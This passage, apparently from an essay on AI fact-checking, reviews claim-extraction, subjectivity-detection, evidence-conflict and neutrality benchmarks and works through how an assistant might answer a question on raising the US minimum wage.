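The second stage resembles how courts consider what a reasonable reader would take a statement to mean. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a sentence says that John emphasised the support he had received in his career, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". John may have talked about mentorship, or the writer may have added that interpretation. The mentorship part is a checkable claim about what John said only on the first reading.

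Researchers tested Claimify, running on GPT-4o, on answers from Microsoft's Copilot. Three people had marked which sentences contained a factual claim, and Claimify's labels matched theirs on 91.8 percent of sentences. It correctly included or left out 87.9 percent of the individual details within sentences, missing about one in eight verifiable details and including about one in nine unverifiable ones. Of the claims it extracted, 99 percent followed from the original text. Two older methods, which have no instructions for sentences without factual claims, extracted "facts" from more than nine in ten such sentences.

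Claimify should extract two facts from the draft's first sentence: the federal minimum is $7.25, and it hasn't gone up since 2009. It should drop "exploitative", which suits a fact-checker, who has no use for a word that can't be checked. But an assistant is about to send the draft to someone, and leaving a word out of the checks doesn't remove it from the answer. The assistant should therefore list everything the first stage removes, and either rewrite those parts or present them as judgements.

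Splitting can also change what a claim means. In another of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, John Smith supports government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but if a search showed that he opposes regulating AI, the software would mark an accurate sentence as false. To measure the problem, the researchers had a model add as much context as possible to each claim, then checked both versions against search results. The verdict changed for about 12 percent of Claimify's claims, and slightly more often for claims from rival methods.

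Splitting the draft into claims could also lose the link between them, which is more important. The second sentence splits easily into "Raising the federal minimum wage to $15 wouldn't cost jobs" and "California's fast-food increase didn't cost jobs", but neither half contains the claim that the first follows from the second. That inference is the weakest part of the sentence, because California raised the minimum by 25% in one industry, whereas $15 would more than double the federal minimum. Software that splits answers should also treat the inference behind a "because" or "so" as a claim to check.

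### Spotting the judgements

CheckThat!, an annual competition for fact-checking software, has tested how well programs can spot sentences that express their author's viewpoint. In the 2025 round, described in *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 1* (Ruggeri, Muti and colleagues, 2025), the organisers built the English test from about 300 sentences sampled from 11 news articles on controversial topics. Three people labelled each sentence subjective or objective. Most teams took an existing language model and trained it further on sentences people had labelled.

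The best English entry had a macro F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.54 for a simple baseline. Macro F1 averages how well a program identifies each of the two kinds of sentence, and a perfect score is 1. The best score was 0.85 in German but only 0.51 in Greek, for which the teams had no training examples.

The people who labelled the English sentences often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A program that matches such labels perfectly has learned only one of the answers that careful readers give.

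Two Ukrainian examples show how hard the labelling is. In one, a vice-chancellor believes that European regulation isn't coping with a task, and in the other, Donald Trump says that Europe has a big problem with immigration. Both sentences report a politician's opinion, yet the one person who labelled the Ukrainian set called the first subjective and the second objective. An assistant shouldn't have to choose one label for such a sentence. We can verify whether Trump said it, but whether the problem is "big" is partly a value judgement.

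The competition's labels also don't show which claims are settled, which an assistant needs to know. "Vaccines cause autism" has the neutral tone of an objective sentence, but it is false. A subjective sentence can contain a fact, so Alam, Struß and colleagues (2026) say in *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab* that software should extract the factual content of such sentences before checking them. Slides from the CheckThat! Lab (2025) include a sentence that blames a public deficit on a "sudden and violent" fall in everything taxable. An objective version could keep the deficit and its cause and drop "violent". A classifier that uses these labels could still help an assistant catch "exploitative" in the draft.

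### Checking whether the evidence agrees

For claims that are verifiable, the software has to find evidence and compare it. Many earlier methods treat everything they retrieve as a single source, so a claim can pass if any document supports it, even when others contradict it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, propose a measure that keeps the documents apart:

1. A language model splits an answer into claims.
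2. It compares each claim with each document, and records whether the document supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant.
3. The software counts the claims that have at least one document on each side. For each claim, it also divides the number of contradicting documents by the number that either support or contradict it, and averages the results.

Suppose a search finds two studies on the claim that California's increase didn't reduce employment. The Berkeley paper supports the claim and the study by Clemens and colleagues contradicts it, so the ratio for this claim is one half.

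The method correctly identified whether the documents conflicted in 93.5 percent of the 2,293 test items. It missed about a tenth of the conflicts but rarely reported one that wasn't there. Liu and colleagues examined 50 of the errors and attributed 28 to faulty labels in the test data.

Liu and colleagues had three models write reports from contradictory documents and found that instructions to hedge and acknowledge conflicts barely helped. With or without these instructions, more than half of the claims had conflicting evidence, and for one model the most detailed instructions raised that share. This may partly reflect how the measure works. "Study A found job losses, while study B found none" is a balanced sentence, but software that splits it in two can find contradicting evidence for each half.

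Showing a model the specific conflicts in its own answer worked better. It raised a small Gemini model's accuracy from 84.9 to 89.0 percent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions from people and models. General instructions to consider the evidence had already raised accuracy to 86.8 percent, so they account for nearly half the gain.

Documents can conflict even when a question is settled. Some test items are about who wrote *Dreams From My Father*, and include planted passages crediting Joe Biden instead of Barack Obama. The software is right to report a conflict, but an assistant that hedged about who wrote the book would be giving false balance. Liu and colleagues treat a lower conflict score as better, so an answer could improve its score by hedging this way. The measure is the behavioural criterion that Dearden rejected for schools, applied to documents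 instead of people. It is more useful as a signal that the assistant should check the sources.

Sometimes the conflict disappears once the claim is more precise. Pages giving different populations for Cleveland, Wisconsin may have figures from different years. If pages give different minimum wages, one may list the federal rate and another a state's.

In other cases most of the sources are wrong. One TruthfulQA question asks whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, and the correct answer is that only importing and selling it are illegal. A model got this right at first, then changed its answer after seeing several authoritative-looking pages that said chewing it was illegal. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives every source equal weight.

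Repeated coverage of the same research makes this worse. If a search on the California claim also returned three news stories about the Berkeley paper, the ratio would fall from one in two to one in five without any new research. If the search missed the study by Clemens and colleagues, the software would report no conflict. Separate studies can also share an error. Dube used the same two official data sets as Clemens and colleagues, so a flaw in those data could affect both studies. The software should trace each document back to the research behind it, count that research once, and note when two studies depend on the same data.

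An assistant also needs a way to tell good sources from bad ones. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, tried to base this on experts' judgment. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) compared three automatic judges of the sources in news answers. One followed rules that experts had written, while two AI coding agents devised their own. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judge with the experts' rules scored 0.79 for agreeing with experts about which sources were bad. The other two scored 0.30 and 0.03. The comparison is preliminary, but it suggests that developers shouldn't expect a capable model to work out good standards for sources by itself.

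### When to state a claim plainly

Even good sources will often leave it unclear whether a claim is settled. A simple formula illustrates what choosing the wording then involves, but a developer would need much more to build a real system.

Let p be the probability that a claim is settled. Let c_o be the cost of stating an open claim as settled, and c_f the cost of false balance, which here means presenting a settled claim as open. A plain statement does harm only if the claim is open, so on average it costs (1 − p) × c_o. Presenting the claim as open does harm only if it is settled, so on average that costs p × c_f. Plain statement is therefore cheaper when

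(1 − p) × c_o < p × c_f

Adding p × c_o to both sides and dividing by (c_o + c_f) gives

p > c_o / (c_o + c_f)

If the two errors are equally bad, the assistant should speak plainly when the claim is more likely than not to be settled.

Suppose a user asks whether a named contractor has cheated customers. A false accusation could ruin the business, so a developer sets c_o at 9 and c_f at 1. The threshold is 9/10, so the assistant needs to be at least 90 percent confident that the accusation is settled before stating it plainly. Another user asks whether it is dangerous to run a petrol generator indoors. A needless warning does little harm, but false doubt could kill someone, so the developer sets c_o at 1 and c_f at 4, which gives a threshold of 1/5. If p were 0.6 in both cases, the assistant would hedge about the contractor but say plainly that running the generator indoors is dangerous.

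The probability p isn't the probability that the claim is true. An assistant might be certain that a drug has a 70 percent chance of working, and therefore treat whether it works as an open question.

The formula also allows only two kinds of answer, which is too few. In the generator example, if p were 0.3, an assistant following the formula would state the danger as fact while considering it probably unproven. It would be more honest to say, "This may be dangerous, so don't do it." The assistant can give firm advice even when it is unsure of the claim, and this avoids most of the harm of either error.

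The numbers assigned to each error are value judgements. Setting c_o at 9 for the contractor means treating a wrongful accusation against a business as nine times as bad as failing to give its customers a clear warning. Research could estimate how much money each side would lose, but not how many cheated customers outweigh one ruined contractor. The contractor and his customers would probably choose different numbers. A developer that picks the numbers settles that disagreement for every user, so it should publish and explain its choices.

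### Judging the whole answer

An answer can mislead even when each of its claims passes every check, like the one that listed only arguments against the death penalty. A person or program therefore has to judge the answer as a whole.

Forum AI's benchmark for AI answers about news and politics tries to do this. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, sort requests into types with separate standards of neutrality, because the same answer can be fair to one request and unfair to another. The company keeps its full decision charts secret, but the two papers describe the main ideas:

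- A factual question might be what the federal minimum wage is. The papers give no detailed rule for these, but they do count false equivalence between strongly and weakly supported claims as a failure.
- A normative question asks what someone should do, such as whether Congress should raise the minimum to $15. The answer should be balanced and shouldn't steer the user.
- A loaded prompt contains a false premise or a pejorative term, as in "Why does Congress protect the exploitative minimum wage?" The answer should correct the premise without overcorrecting.
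- A directed prompt asks for one side, such as a speech in favour of $15. Writing the speech is neutral, and refusing to write it is a failure.
- Open-ended questions may invite an answer about how complicated an issue is. Such an answer needs real complexity behind it, and mustn't use "nuance" as cover for a one-sided case.

To set these standards, Forum AI interviewed senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and former officials. It showed them actual AI answers and asked how they judged each one, rather than asking for general principles. Staff turned the interviews into named rules with examples of answers that pass and fail. Other specialists then tested the rules, and the company revised them until the specialists mostly agreed. A senior expert settled the remaining disputes, and when a larger group still couldn't agree, the group took a majority vote.

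A vote produces a label even when the experts have good reasons to disagree. Goldfarb and colleagues admit that this hides ambiguity, which they plan to record in future. An assistant trained on the current labels could become overconfident on the questions that divided the experts.

On new examples, pairs of experts judged whether an answer was neutral, and their agreement was 0.72 (Krippendorff's alpha). An automatic judge had a weighted F1 score of 0.86 against the final expert labels, which is about as well as one could hope it would do given how much the experts agreed with each other.

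The experts agreed much less about whether individual claims were true. Their agreement was 0.39, below the 0.67 that Forum AI aims for, and the automatic judge scored 0.75. Wilde and colleagues found that most of the disagreement was about how strictly to read a claim. One example was the claim that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Experts can agree on which governments have said so and still disagree about whether they amount to "most".

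The judge also tended to reject claims that experts accepted. But a senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these cases and found that about 60 percent were correct rejections or involved real ambiguity.

NewsBench's experts marked a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and marked it true in cases of legitimate disagreement, so a "true" label doesn't mean the claim is settled, either. Under that rule, "A $15 federal minimum would reduce employment" and "A $15 federal minimum wouldn't reduce employment" could both count as true. The rule is reasonable for catching errors, but an assistant can't use such labels to estimate p.

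Checking facts can miss many slanted answers, as results for four models from May 2026 show. GPT-5.5 had the highest share of answers with no claim that the judge considered false, at 91.1 percent, but only 74.8 percent of its answers passed on neutrality. Since 25.2 percent failed on neutrality and at most 8.9 percent could have failed on both, at least 16 percent were slanted without any detected falsehood.

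Small error rates also add up across an answer. The judge rated about 4 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's claims false, but the model's answers contained 17 claims on average, and 41 percent of the answers had at least one false claim.

These figures depend on the judges, which may make the same mistakes as the models they assess. The factuality judge used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 ranked first on factuality. That ranking may be correct, and the judge could search the web. But, as in OpenAI's bias test, a mistake shared by the judge and the model it assesses would count as a success.

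In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four models rate the neutrality of 1,394 pairs of articles about politicians, one from Wikipedia and one from Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's Grok model writes. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral, so a model can detect slant in its own work. But the gap was smallest in Grok's ratings. Grok rated 66 percent of Grokipedia's articles neutral and 70 percent of Wikipedia's, compared with 15 and 35 percent for Claude. This is only weak evidence that Grok favoured its own work, because DeepSeek's gap was almost as small.

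The judges differed far more in how strict they were. Claude called 25 percent of all the articles neutral, while DeepSeek called 86.9 percent neutral. Vlahos and colleagues had no human ratings to show which was more accurate. A developer who used only Claude could conclude that most of the articles were biased, while one who used only DeepSeek could conclude that few were.

Using a judge from another company helps, but not enough, since the companies train their models on much of the same text. The developer should also have people with different politics rate a sample of answers, and compare their ratings with the judge's. If the two sets of ratings differ mainly on answers that favour one party, the judge probably has a slant.

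### The minimum-wage answer

The U.S. Department of Labor's *State Minimum Wage Laws*, updated in July 2026, confirms the figure for the federal minimum wage in the assistant's draft. That minimum also applies to covered employers in states such as Alabama that have no minimum of their own. In December, CBS News' *16 states and dozens of communities will raise their minimum wage* reported that the federal minimum still hadn't changed.

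The assistant should add state minimum wages, because the draft gives the impression that everyone on a minimum wage earns $7.25. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Sixteen states will raise their minimum wages on January 1*, the January 1 increases will give more than 6.6 million workers a raise, and Michigan will join 17 other states with a minimum of at least $15. The institute favours higher minimum wages, but anyone can check these rates against state law.

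The table shows how the draft's eight claims come out.

| Claim | Label | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| The federal minimum is $7.25 | Settled | It is verifiable, and official records confirm it |
| It hasn't gone up since 2009 | Settled | It is verifiable, and official records confirm it |
| It is "exploitative" | Characterisation | The context test: a user who asked for information would read it as part of the facts |
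| California's fast-food increase didn't cost jobs | Open | It is verifiable, but careful studies disagree |
| A $15 federal minimum wouldn't cost jobs | Open | It is verifiable, but the evidence is too weak to decide it |
| California's result shows what $15 would do nationally | Open, and doubtful | It is verifiable, but the two increases differ greatly in size and scope |
| $15 would mean higher pay for the lowest-paid workers | Settled once reworded | It holds for the hourly pay of covered workers below $15 who keep their jobs |
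| $15 is a good idea | Value judgement | The verifiability test: no evidence alone could show it to be false |

The fifth claim matters most to the answer. The California studies have conflicting results, and none measures the effect of doubling the minimum in a low-wage state. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the effect of a $15 federal minimum in 2019. Prices and wages have risen a lot since then, and more states have reached $15, so the same law would probably affect fewer workers now.

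If the assistant puts the chance that this claim is settled at 5 percent, the formula favours a plain statement only if false balance is more than 19 times as bad as overconfidence, which is hard to believe. The assistant should say that the effect is uncertain and how large it might be. If it said only that "economists disagree", the user could imagine anything from no effect to mass unemployment.

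The whole question is normative, so the answer should explain what the choice depends on without steering the user. The assistant could write:

*"That depends on how you weigh higher pay against the risk of lost jobs, and the effects would vary a lot by state. The federal minimum is $7.25 an hour and hasn't changed since 2009, but many states set a higher one. From 1 January, 18 states will be at $15 or more. A federal $15 would change much less there than in Texas or Alabama, where it would more than double the minimum.*

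*"Covered workers who earn less than $15 now and keep their jobs would get a higher hourly wage. How many would lose work is uncertain. Studies of California's recent fast-food increase range from a small loss of jobs to a small gain, but a national $15 would be a much bigger jump in some places. In 2019 the Congressional Budget Office's middle estimate was 1.3 million jobs lost, with a likely range from about zero to 3.7 million. The number could be different today.*

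*"If raising the pay of people in work matters most to you, you may think that risk is worth taking. If you think no policy should price the least employable out of a job, you may prefer a smaller increase, or one that varies by region. If you tell me your state, I can look at what would change there."*

The answer leaves out "exploitative" because the user didn't ask about it and the facts are clear without it. If she asks whether $7.25 is exploitative, the assistant can explain that this depends on what makes a wage unfair, and show how a Marxist and a Lockean would each judge it.

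She might also reply, "Just tell me yes or no." The assistant still has no evidence that would make her question factual, but it can give her a short answer that depends on her priorities: "Yes, if you'd accept some risk of job losses for higher pay; otherwise, no."
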